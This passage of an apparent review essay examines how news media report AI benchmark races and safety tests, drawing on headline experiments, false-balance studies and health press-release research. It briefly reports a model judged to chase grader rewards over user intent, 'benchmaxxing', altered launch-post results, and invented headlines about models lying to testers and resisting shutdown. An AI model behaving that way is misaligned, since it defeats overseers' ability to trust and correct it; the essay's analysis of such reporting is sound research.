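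Other writers reported both numbers from the start. ARC Prize's launch-day post, which Marcus (2026) reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, gave 63% first and then 99% with the adapter. The programmer Willison included both on his blog, along with the costs, and pointed out that Fable 5 had no published score for comparison. In a trade magazine, the headline of Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026) gave the lower figure first and then mentioned the much higher score with an adapter. In late October, EconoTimes put both scores in the headline of *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) and noted that the setups were different.

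These stories are too few to show how common the omission was, but they do show that the setup fits in a headline, so lack of space is a poor reason to leave it out. The writers' sources may explain the difference. Willison cited ARC Prize's page, which gave both scores, while Techzine summarised what OpenAI had chosen to highlight. That would fit supply-side accounts of media bias, in which sources shape the coverage.

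Developers' figures can also change after reporters have used them. TNW describes an investigation by Fortune, which compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered results. One was the score of a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Many headline leads are no bigger than the noise in most evaluations, which OpenAI told Fortune is a few percentage points.

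### Does the election comparison hold?

Roth and Voitl (2024), in *Jockeying for attention*, an article for the Reynolds Journalism Institute, argue that reporters should apply the lessons of election coverage to AI. They write that horse-race stories tend to exaggerate the leader's strengths and the trailing competitors' weaknesses. They see the same habit in a Wall Street Journal article on how Apple "fell behind" in AI. They borrow a rule from the journalism professor Jay Rosen: "Not the odds, but the stakes." For AI, that means more reporting on safety, jobs, bias, the environment, regulation and collaboration between organisations.

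They also quote the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who warns that horses run on tracks but AI progress does not follow a straight line. Reporters who extrapolate from recent gains may therefore mislead readers about the pace of future progress. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are consistent with the warning, though reporters could easily have erred by expecting too little. The best standard score rose from 7.8% to 30.2% to 62.7% within months, and Fable 5.2 reached 79% in November.

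Roth and Voitl offer no experiment on readers of AI news, so their case depends on how closely AI leaderboards resemble election races. One difference is that an election count eventually shows which pollsters were wrong, while no later event settles whether a leaderboard's standard or adapted setup was the right one to report. A lead may also be brief, as when first place on AA-3D changed hands within a week.

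A narrow lead also matters less among AI models than in an election, because the second-best model can still have millions of users, while a losing candidate gets no share of the office. A headline about such a lead is therefore harder to justify.

In another respect, rankings are more useful in AI than in elections. A poll measures a candidate's popularity, which has little to do with how well that candidate would govern. A benchmark score is imperfect evidence about the product itself, and many readers are choosing which product to use. Zoizner's finding that strategic coverage reduces substantive knowledge may therefore not apply to AI, because a story about test scores contains some substance. It is also uncertain whether the finding on cynicism applies, because strategy stories present politicians as people who will do what it takes to win, while a plain leaderboard story doesn't cover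 motives. Stories about companies rerunning tests until the number improves, which two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW call "benchmaxxing", are more like political strategy stories.

Overall rank is a crude guide even for a buyer. Artificial Analysis put GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on its Intelligence Index, with 62 points to 65, but first on tests of robotics and scientific research workflows. Mowshowitz notes that Fable's lead disappears when users turn its effort setting down one step from the maximum, leaving the top models tied at 62. Someone paying per task might reasonably accept a score of 62 for a lower price. Unlike voters, who must choose one candidate, a company can use one model for physics and another for routine programming, so it needs results by task.

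Lawmakers can have good reasons to care about relative position. If they are considering a rule that would slow domestic developers, they may want to know how many months foreign rivals would need to catch up, but benchmark points do not convert neatly into time. In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a seemingly comfortable 22-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI overtook it at the start of September.

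Iyengar and colleagues suggested that journalists who want people to read about the issues could poll voters on policy and write horse-race stories about the results. The AI equivalent would be to rank models on safety. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, did something like this in November with a benchmark called GDPx. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on alignment, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. Mowshowitz quotes the result but considers Astra "pretty misaligned", because it tends to pursue what an automated grader will reward instead of what the user wanted. Both judgements could be right, since they concern different behaviour, but a single ranking would show only the first.

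## Experiments on negative and conflict headlines, applied to AI safety tests

Most safety tests do not rank models, so reporters can't cover them as a race. The tests can still produce bad news or a dispute, and editors value both. Experiments with real headlines have measured how strongly bad news attracts readers. Most research on conflict is about climate change coverage, in which reporters often made scientists look more divided than they were.

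### Headline trials at Upworthy

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012, became famous for its catchy headlines. Its editors often had to propose 25 for one story, and they tested the most promising by showing each visitor one at random and counting the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) draws on a dataset of 22,743 of these trials, run between 2013 and 2015. Many varied only the picture, so the main analysis covered 12,448 trials, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. All the headlines in a trial led to the same story, so differences between stories could not explain why people clicked one headline more often than another.

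The researchers used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate (the share of people shown a headline who click on it) by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Upworthy's readers favored negative wording even though the site promoted itself as a source of positive news.

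These percentages are relative, and the effect on any one headline is tiny. A negative word raised the average click-through rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three more clicks for every 10,000 people. A typical headline in the trials had about 3,800 views and 52 clicks, so a negative word added roughly one click. Other features of a headline can matter far more. In a trial of four headlines for a story about a girl and some cartoons, the one containing "crushed" had a rate of 1.10% and the one containing "troubling" had 0.66%, although both words count as negative.

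The type of bad news also mattered. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words expressing sadness, fear and anger would attract clicks. Sad words increased clicks, but fearful words reduced them by about as much, and the result for anger was inconclusive. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may encourage sharing, which is public, more than reading, which is private. If the same holds for AI news, a headline that makes a model sound frightening could lose readers.

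Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive of trials, reported that Upworthy might not have randomised 22% of them properly. The likely cause was a server that stored one version of a page and showed it to everyone for a while before switching to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect trials and got nearly identical results.

### From one headline to many choices

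An editor could not have noticed an effect this small in a single trial. Suppose an editor shows each of two headlines to 3,800 people and keeps the one that gets more clicks. If the headlines are equally appealing except that one has an extra negative word, the negative one will win only about 55% of the time, because the word adds about one click and chance moves the totals by much more. Over 1,000 stories, negative headlines would win about 550 times and the others about 450.

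Small preferences also multiply along the chain from test to headline. If five successive choices by reporters, editors and readers each favoured alarming results by 55 to 45, the odds that a story is alarming would rise by a factor of

(55 / 45)⁵ = 2.7

If 10% of published safety results were alarming, about 23% of the results readers saw would be alarming. These figures are only an illustration, because the Upworthy trials measured just one of these choices. The trials compared headlines for the same story, so they did not test whether readers prefer a story about a failed safety test to one about a passed test.

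### What people choose and what they say they want

A laboratory study by Trussler and Soroka (2013), *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames*, let people choose between stories. The researchers told about 100 students at McGill University in Canada that a computer would track their eye movements while they watched television news. The students first had to read whatever they liked from a web page of 30 headlines about Canadian politics, supposedly to set up the equipment. There was no eye tracking, and the researchers were recording which stories the students opened. The deception made students less likely to pick what they thought they ought to read.

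Students opened 9.5% of the negative stories on their pages and 8.5% of the positive ones. The difference was not statistically significant, even after the researchers controlled for where each headline appeared and how long students had to read. Tone made no difference for stories about policy, but it did for stories about political strategy and competition, where students opened 8.8% of the negative ones and 5.9% of the positive ones.

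There were also signs that Canadian students preferred negative stories while foreign students did not. Trussler and Soroka think people with a stake in events may find bad news more informative, which would make the preference sensible. Someone whose employer is about to adopt an AI model has a similar reason to open a story about the model's failures.

Afterwards, the students said whether they found political news too negative and whether they wanted more or less horse-race coverage. Neither answer predicted which stories they had opened, so students who disliked negative news were no more likely than the others to avoid it. The study had few students, and each opened only about three stories, so it could easily have missed a modest link. Still, readers who ask for calmer AI coverage may not choose to read it.

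### Does bad news spread further?

Sharing may be a stronger incentive than clicks, because a shared story reaches people who never visit the outlet's site. In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) collected 95,282 articles published by the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post between 2019 and 2021, and counted the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to each one. Negative articles received 1.91 times as many shares as positive ones after the researchers controlled for features such as length and publication date. They received 98% more shares on Facebook and 34% more on Twitter.

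These effects are far larger than Upworthy's 2.3%, but the two measure different things. Watson and colleagues compared different stories and could not randomise them. News of a deadly Covid wave, for example, was negative but also important, so people might have shared it widely whatever its tone. Software also labelled each article's tone from its individual words, which is a crude method, and automated accounts may have inflated some of the counts.

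A larger study, *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025), found the opposite pattern in 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Negative posts received about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no significant difference in shares. The results may differ partly because Talaga and colleagues counted responses to the outlets' own posts, while Watson and colleagues counted links posted by any account. The two teams also defined negativity differently. We therefore can't safely assume that a failed AI safety test will spread further online just because it is bad news.

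### Conflict and false balance

Reporters often cover a dispute by quoting both sides. This is usually fair in politics, but it can mislead readers when nearly all the experts are on one side, a problem known as false balance. In the best-known study, *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) read a random sample of 636 stories on global warming published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether humans were contributing to warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural changes explained all of it. Another 35% included both views but favoured the view that humans were contributing, which was closer to the scientific consensus.

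Boykoff and Boykoff say this happens partly because a reporter without the time or expertise to check a claim can quote an opponent instead. Reporters covering AI face the same temptation when a developer and an outside tester disagree about a technical result on launch day.

The paper also criticised newspapers for balance in covering what governments should do, where 78% of the relevant stories gave both sides similar attention. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepted that newspapers had described the science with false balance, but objected that the paper had confused scientific findings with what people should do about them. This is a good objection, because scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but whether a carbon tax is worth its cost also depends on people's priorities. Reporters therefore have better reason to quote both sides on policy than on the science.

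Quoting one expert from each side can distort readers' sense of how much experts agree, even when the article also prints the full count. In the experiments in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), all participants saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side, and some also read comments from one expert on each side. Ratings of expert agreement reflected the count less clearly among participants who read the comments than among those who saw only the count.

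News stories may leave out expert consensus more often than they create false balance. In *When experts talk, does anyone listen?*, Merkley (2019) analysed more than 280,000 US news stories on ten issues where scientists or economists largely agree. The stories tended to favour the experts' position and only occasionally cited a dissenting expert. But they very rarely mentioned that the experts agreed, and when they did, the mention usually appeared amid claims and counterclaims from politicians.

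### Why AI is a harder case

Climate reporters could have compared their stories with a broad scientific consensus, but there is none on the most serious AI risks. Well-informed researchers disagree about how likely these risks are and about what current tests show, as in the dispute over "scheming" research described earlier. A story that quotes both sides may therefore describe the field accurately.

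Conflict coverage can still distort the debate about AI risk. A reporter who wants a lively argument may pair someone who expects AI to destroy humanity with someone who thinks the whole subject is hype, and leave out the many researchers in between. Inkstain's distinction also applies here. If testers publish a transcript in which a model lies, reporters should not treat a company's general assurance that its models are honest as equal evidence about whether the lie happened. How often the model would lie in ordinary use may be a real dispute, and whether a government should restrict the model is partly a question of values.

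The Journalist's Resource, a website for reporters, recommends telling readers how expert opinion is split. It describes an experiment in which 759 people read versions of an invented story about pollution from medicines. Those who read how the experts were split were more certain about what scientists believed. Reporters covering AI can give this information only when someone has surveyed experts on the specific question. A survey on whether AI is dangerous in general does not show how many researchers accept a particular test.

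### Predictions for AI safety tests

These studies, together with the news values described earlier, suggest three predictions about AI headlines. The table illustrates each prediction with an invented pair of headlines. The headlines in each pair are the same length because Robertson and colleagues found that longer headlines attracted more clicks.

| Prediction | Should attract more readers | Should attract fewer |
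|---|---|---|
| Failures beat passes | AI model lied to testers in safety trial | AI model told testers truth in safety trial |
| Human against machine beats statistics | AI model fought engineers trying to switch it off | AI model resisted shutdown in 4% of test runs |
| Named villains beat error rates | Company boss released AI that gives out dangerous answers | Company AI gave dangerous answers to 2% of requests |

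The prediction that failures attract more readers has the most support, but surprise could produce the same pattern, because a failure is unusual as well as bad when most models pass. Researchers could separate the two explanations by choosing a test that nearly every model fails. On that test, a pass should attract more readers than a failure if readers want surprising news, and fewer if they prefer bad news.

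The evidence that human-against-machine stories attract readers is weaker. At McGill, students opened 10.5% of the policy stories and 7.5% of the stories about strategy and conflict. Researchers found the opposite with the CD-ROM during a US election. The gap at McGill was small among students strongly interested in politics. If AI news works the same way, stories about a clash between a model and its engineers should appeal most to people who already follow the subject, and might put off others.

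Two findings suggest that blaming a person would attract readers. Matias describes another study of the Upworthy archive, in which pronouns such as "he", "she" and "they" raised click-through rates. Watson and colleagues found that negativity increased sharing more when an article was mainly about politicians the newspaper's readers would tend to oppose. Neither study tested blame directly, and a pronoun can also refer to someone the headline praises. Naming an AI company's chief executive would also add little if most readers didn't know who that was.

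A news site could test all three predictions, but it would need many readers. At Upworthy's average click-through rate, a trial of two headlines needs about 2.1 million views of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.3% difference. A 10% difference would require about 110,000 views of each. A smaller site could combine results from many pairs of headlines, as Robertson and colleagues did.

### The nearest experiments on AI

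No published trial appears to have randomised headlines about AI evaluations. The closest experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), measured opinions instead of clicks. It surveyed 815 people in the US before and after they read several pages about AI. After reading articles warning of catastrophe, one group of 97 had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that safety testing works. But the questions about testing were different the second time, which may explain part of the drop in confidence.

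The other 718 people read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described the systems in human terms, such as saying they think and make decisions, and others did not. The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions, including their confidence in safety testing. Human-like descriptions of AI could still attract more clicks, which the study could not measure because Hou and colleagues gave people the articles instead of letting them choose.

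## Comparisons of health research, press releases and news stories

Headline experiments measure what readers choose, but a claim can change long before an editor writes the headline. Health news is the best place to see where this happens, because medical findings usually appear first in a peer-reviewed paper, universities keep their press releases online, and databases store the news stories. Researchers can compare the three to find where a claim became stronger, then check years later whether the finding held up. No study of AI evaluations on the same scale appears to exist.

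### Where exaggeration starts

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, with the original papers and 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers, claims of cause and effect when the study had found only a correlation, and claims about people when the study used animals, cells or simulations.

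Coders rated causal claims on a seven-point scale. Saying that wine "is associated with" cancer ranks below saying that it "might increase" the risk, and saying outright that it increases the risk ranks highest. Coders took the main claim from the title and first two sentences of each release and story, and counted it as exaggerated if it ranked above the claims in the paper's abstract and discussion. Coding each set of documents took three to four hours.

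In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the work with 348 releases issued by the same universities in 2014 and 2015. The table shows both sets of results.

| Kind of exaggeration | Years | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated when the release did | Stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
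|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Cause from correlation | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals or cells to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals or cells to people | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

In 2011, 81% of stories made an exaggerated causal claim when the press release had exaggerated, compared with 18% when it had not, so the odds were about 20 times higher (4.3 to 1 versus 0.22 to 1). Given the number of stories in each group, these percentages suggest that about seven in ten of the exaggerated causal stories followed an exaggerated release, and that reporters added the exaggeration in the rest.

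The replication confirmed the results for causal claims and animal research, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect the reason is how exaggerated advice was defined. Under that definition, a press officer who adds a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate counts as exaggerating, because the warning goes beyond the paper.

These findings are also correlations, so press officers and reporters may have independently made the same mistake about some papers. But reporters clearly rely on releases, since 64% of the UK stories included a quotation copied from one. Scientists share the blame for mistakes in releases because they normally approve the text.

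The comparison also treats the paper as the standard, although papers can contain exaggerated claims. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) examined 168 papers based on correlations and estimated that 40% already made causal claims. A story that repeated such a claim accurately would not count as exaggerated.

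### Does exaggeration win coverage?

Sumner and colleagues found no clear evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, though they had expected it. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one story, compared with 50% of the others. The gap was also seven percentage points for advice and for animal research, and none of the three gaps was statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues found no significant increase in coverage when they replicated the study either.

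*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined press releases from medical and scientific journals. News coverage was 17 percentage points higher for releases with exaggerated causal claims, though this difference could have been due to chance, and 19 points lower for releases with exaggerated advice.

The three studies make eight comparisons, and exaggerated releases did better in seven of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same release can appear in several comparisons. Still, Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, though the result was barely statistically significant. They also describe an experiment in which trainee journalists chose among releases that differed only in the strength of the claim and the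 presence of a caveat. Neither seemed to affect the choice, and the trainees mostly said they had picked stories for the topic and the size of the audience. Exaggeration therefore does not reliably get a release into the news, but the studies are too small to rule out a modest advantage.

### First findings and positive findings

Coverage can mislead even when every press release is careful, if reporters choose the less reliable studies. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017) started with 4,723 studies of links between diseases and possible risk factors, such as genes or smoking. Other researchers had later pooled the results of all the studies on each question in meta-analyses. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues counted a finding as confirmed if the meta-analysis agreed with it and the original effect was no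 more than twice as large as the pooled one.

The meta-analyses confirmed 48.7% of the 156 studies that newspapers had covered. They confirmed 34% of those that were the first study of a question and 56.3% of the later ones. Newspapers nevertheless covered 13.1% of first studies and only 2.4% of later ones. This preference for first studies was strongest for risks that people cannot change, such as genes. For habits such as smoking, newspapers covered first and later studies at about the same rate.

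Newspapers rarely covered studies with null results, meaning no significant link. They covered none of the 174 first studies with null results. Of the 103 later studies they covered, 14 had null results.

An example with invented numbers shows why first findings are less reliable than replicated ones. Suppose scientists test 100 possible risk factors, of which 10 are real. Their studies detect half of the real risks and wrongly report 5% of the other factors as risks. The first round produces 5 true findings and 4.5 false ones, so if a newspaper reports them all, about 53% of its reports will be correct. If the scientists then repeat the 9.5 positive studies, they will confirm 2.5 true findings and about 0.2 false ones. If the newspaper waited for the second round, about 92% of its reports would be correct, but it would miss half of the real risks found in the first.

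First findings also tend to be too large. A small study can reach statistical significance only if it finds a big effect, so significant results from small studies are often inflated by chance. *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False* (Gonon, Konsman and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In 1996 scientists reported a gene variant in 49% of children with ADHD and 21% of other children. Meta-analyses later put the figures at 23% and 17%. Newspapers published 19 articles about the first study and none about the 15 studies that followed it.

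Readers therefore seldom learn that later research has contradicted a finding. In the larger sample, 234 newspaper articles covered 35 initial findings that meta-analyses later contradicted. Four articles reported a refutation, all about the link between one gene and depression.

Newspapers' preference for first findings explains only part of the problem. If they had covered only the later studies in the sample, the share of reported studies that were confirmed would still have been only 56%, up from 49%.

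Press offices also choose which studies to promote. According to *Media Coverage, Journal Press Releases and Editorials*, medical journals issued releases for 49% of the observational studies in one sample but only 18% of the randomised trials, which are usually better evidence of cause and effect. A reporter who relied on releases would have been choosing from an unrepresentative selection of studies.

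### A trial of more careful press releases

If exaggeration often starts in the release, changing the release might improve the news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine UK press offices sent them 312 releases before publication, and they randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation and "increases" for an experiment. For the second, they suggested an explicit statement of whether the study could establish cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the control group got only a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could refuse any suggested change. The researchers then examined 2,257 news items.

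The researchers compared the releases by randomly assigned group, whatever the press office did with the suggestions. They also compared them by final wording, which loses the benefit of randomisation.

| Outcome | Random groups: suggestion made / not made | Final wording: careful / not careful |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main claim in the story matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
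| Story included a statement about cause and effect | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |
| Release with such a statement got coverage | 53% / 56% | 66% / 52% |

Only the headline result was significant in the random groups, mainly because many press offices had already become careful. Among releases on observational studies, 82% had a suitably cautious main claim without any suggestion, compared with 91% with a suggestion. Bratton and colleagues had seen a similar change after the 2014 paper drew attention to the problem. The rate of causal overstatement in university and BMJ releases fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% a year later, but it had been 19% in 2011, so some of the fall may have been chance.

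Adams and colleagues conclude that caution is unlikely to reduce coverage. Coverage was 55% whether or not they had suggested more careful wording of the main claim. The trial is less reassuring about explicit statements on cause and effect, because these appeared in only 40% of the releases for which the researchers had suggested them, and in 17% of the others. Even if adding a statement cut a release's chance of coverage by a quarter, the random groups would differ by only about three points. The trial found a difference of that size, which could easily be due to chance. Releases that did carry a statement were covered more often (66% against 52%), perhaps because caveats make a release more credible, or because press officers add them to studies they already expect to do well.

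The other rows show that when a release explicitly stated a limitation, 80% of the stories left it out. Stories kept careful wording in the main claim much more often, even in headlines, which reporters usually don't write. A press officer who wants readers to know about a limitation should therefore build it into the main claim.

### Asking an outside expert

Reporters can also check a claim with someone who had no part in the research, but few do. Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019), in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, found a new quotation from an independent expert in 7.5% of UK health stories and 7.0% of Dutch ones. Of the stories with such a quotation, 13% exaggerated a causal claim, compared with 28% of the rest. But only 46 of the stories they could assess quoted an independent expert, and reporters with time to call one may be more careful anyway. New quotations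 in general, mostly from the researchers whose work was being reported, made no difference to exaggeration.

Expert-reaction services, which now cover AI, make this check easier by collecting comments from scientists and sending them to reporters. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* of a new model, published in the UK on 29 September 2026, quoted several named academics. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but called for independent oversight, and warned that training a model to pass the tests it had failed would not necessarily fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that testing AI agents one at a time may not predict how they behave in groups.

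The comments also show a limit of such services in AI, where experts sometimes have too little information to check a result and can only explain the general problem. Health experts can usually read the paper, but Barez had to guess what OpenAI meant by two of its safety concerns, and Baronchelli said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

### What carries over to AI

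The finding about wording probably applies to AI, since it depends on how reporters use source material under time pressure. If a release opens with "AI model lies to its operators" and waits until the sixth paragraph to explain that testers designed the scenario to provoke lying, the health evidence suggests that most stories would omit the explanation. Stories would be more likely to include it if the release opened with "AI model lies in test designed to provoke it".

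Health press officers also have more guidance than researchers who work on language models. Bossema and colleagues describe a labelling scheme that shows reporters whether a study was peer-reviewed, what type of study it was, and whether it involved people or animals. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, found little published advice for these researchers, and recommends explaining what words such as "reason" mean in context and describing any benchmark behind a claim. A similar label for AI evaluations could name the model version, the organisation that ran the test and the kind of scenario.

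The preference for positive first findings probably applies to AI evaluations too, so a first safety test that finds nothing wrong will probably get little attention. The 34% confirmation rate probably doesn't apply, because a correlation in a small sample may be pure chance, while a transcript of a model lying records something that happened. Later work is more likely to change how the transcript is interpreted, for example by showing that the prompt encouraged the lie or that the behaviour is rare in ordinary use.

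AI coverage is harder to check than health coverage partly because many AI results appear without peer review. Reporters may not mention this. *Reporting preprints in the media during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that 59% of South African online news reports of unreviewed Covid papers gave no sign that the findings were provisional. Review can improve both the science and the wording. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, and its developers responded to reviewers by describing it in less human terms and adding technical detail. But reviewed papers can still contain hype. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) found that sensational language in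 abstracts at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose by about half between 2015 and 2024.

Another difference is that an AI developer often does the research, publicizes it and sells the product. A university gains prestige from an exaggerated release, while a developer may gain customers. The developer has an incentive to exaggerate high scores and reassuring safety results, whereas an outside group that wants attention for its work may do better with an alarming result. Researchers can still compare a launch announcement with the system card, but because the same company wrote both, agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between a press release and a peer-reviewed paper.

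A model may become unavailable before anyone repeats the test. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of fifteen models tested between 30 May and 11 June 2026 were unavailable by mid-July. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 uses of models in biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the developer had retired the model by publication or planned to do so within two years. Research is also slow to appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covered 1,845 publications and found that the typical model was 474 days old when a comparison was published.

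Other testers can repeat an AI evaluation in days, much faster than they could repeat most health studies, but only while the model is available. After the model is withdrawn, they can test only its successor, and a different result does not show that the first was wrong, because the model has changed. Readers who remember the original story may also go on applying it to a product that no longer exists.

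## Content analyses of AI news

Researchers who study AI coverage have mostly looked only at news articles and counted what is in them, whereas health researchers could follow a claim from the paper to the press release to the news story. The counts show which risks reporters write about and whose views they repeat. These counts have also led to a dispute about whether the news makes AI look too good or too frightening.

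### How a content analysis works

Researchers choose a sample of articles and define the categories they want to count. People or software then assign each article or sentence to a category, which is called coding. Finally, the researchers check whether different coders assign the same categories.

Coders sometimes agree by luck. If two people each label 65% of sentences "negative" at random, they will still agree on about 55% of them (0.65² + 0.35²). A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

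kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these coders actually agreed on 75% of the sentences, kappa would be 0.45, a little under half of the possible improvement on chance.

When a language model does the coding, researchers compare its labels with human ones, often using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the model finds. F1 combines the two and equals 1 when both are perfect.

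### AI risks in six countries' news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They searched for 40 keywords, such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition", and found 178,172 articles on established news sites. They could download only 31,252, because the rest were missing or behind a paywall or sign-up page. GPT-4o identified 12,385 articles that described at least one harm from AI and sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks.

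The table shows the share of these 12,385 articles that mentioned each kind of risk. An article could mention several, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of risk | All six countries | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36% | South Africa, 45% | Israel, 25% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33% | Australia, 39% | US, 31% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | Israel, 26% | India, 16% |
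| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19% | Israel, 21% | Australia, 14% |
| Misinformation | 19% | Australia, 22% | Israel, 15% |
| Privacy and security | 15% | Israel, 19% | US, 14% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9% | UK, 11% | Israel, 6% |

Socioeconomic and environmental risks, such as job losses, inequality and energy use, rank first overall mainly because US outlets supplied 64% of the articles. They led only in the US and South Africa, while misuse led in the other four countries. If each country counted equally, the two categories would be almost level, at about 35% each. The results for the countries with the fewest articles each depend heavily on one outlet. The Daily Maverick published 148 of the 206 South African articles, and the Jerusalem Post published 190 of the 266 Israeli ones.

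The human-computer interaction category covers people relying too much on AI or losing control over their decisions, as when a doctor accepts an AI model's diagnosis without checking it. It had the lowest share in every country, but GPT-4o was also worst at recognising it, with an F1 of 0.76 against an average of 0.90. The F1 score does not show whether GPT-4o missed more cases than it wrongly included. If precision and recall were both 0.76, the two kinds of error would cancel out and the category's 9% share would be about right. If precision were 0.95 and recall 0.63, the F1 would be the same but the true share would be about 14%. That would still be slightly below privacy and security, so the low ranking is probably correct.

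The 19% for AI system safety does not measure how often the news covered safety tests. That category would include a test in which a model deceived its operators, but also a complaint that a chatbot makes mistakes. A red-teaming result about weapons might count as misuse instead.

### Left and right in the US

Allaham and colleagues also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-wing outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental risks in 25.7% of their articles and left-wing outlets in 36.7%. But the right-centre group had the highest figure, 40.2%, so political leaning alone doesn't explain the differences well. More than 90% of the right-centre articles came from three business publications, Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business, which probably mention these risks more because they cover jobs and markets. The right-wing group was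 only about 6% of the US sample, and most of its articles came from Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller.

Right-wing outlets gave more attention than left-wing ones to misuse (43.1% compared with 36.2%) and to discrimination and toxicity (36.1% compared with 24.9%). The two sides often meant different things by these risks. On discrimination, right-wing outlets wrote about Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour. On misuse, each side worried that AI would spread the other side's political views.

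In coverage of AI system safety, left-wing outlets also tended to describe unreliable models with guardrails that users could easily break, while right-wing outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control. Allaham and colleagues give these as examples and did not count how often each appeared. If the pattern is general, one outlet could present a red-teaming result as evidence of shoddy work and another could present the same result as evidence of a threat to humanity.

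### Before and after ChatGPT

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared AI coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. The number of articles rose about sixfold, from 132 to 842 a month, although they report a tenfold increase in the abstract.

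The researchers used software to label semantic frames in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A semantic frame, as distinct from the frame of a news story, is the kind of situation that a word brings to mind. "Warn", for example, implies a speaker and a message. Unlike a count of negative words, this method can distinguish an article in which experts warn about AI from one in which AI warns doctors about a disease.

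The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. This is weaker evidence of alarm than it looks, because the average article also mentioned AI more often (11.8 times, up from 8.8). If each mention had been as likely as before to carry a danger frame, the extra mentions alone could have raised the share to about 47%. The share of all frames that concerned danger is a better measure because it does not depend on article length, and it rose from 1.76% to 2.19%. Warnings became three times as common relative to other frames.

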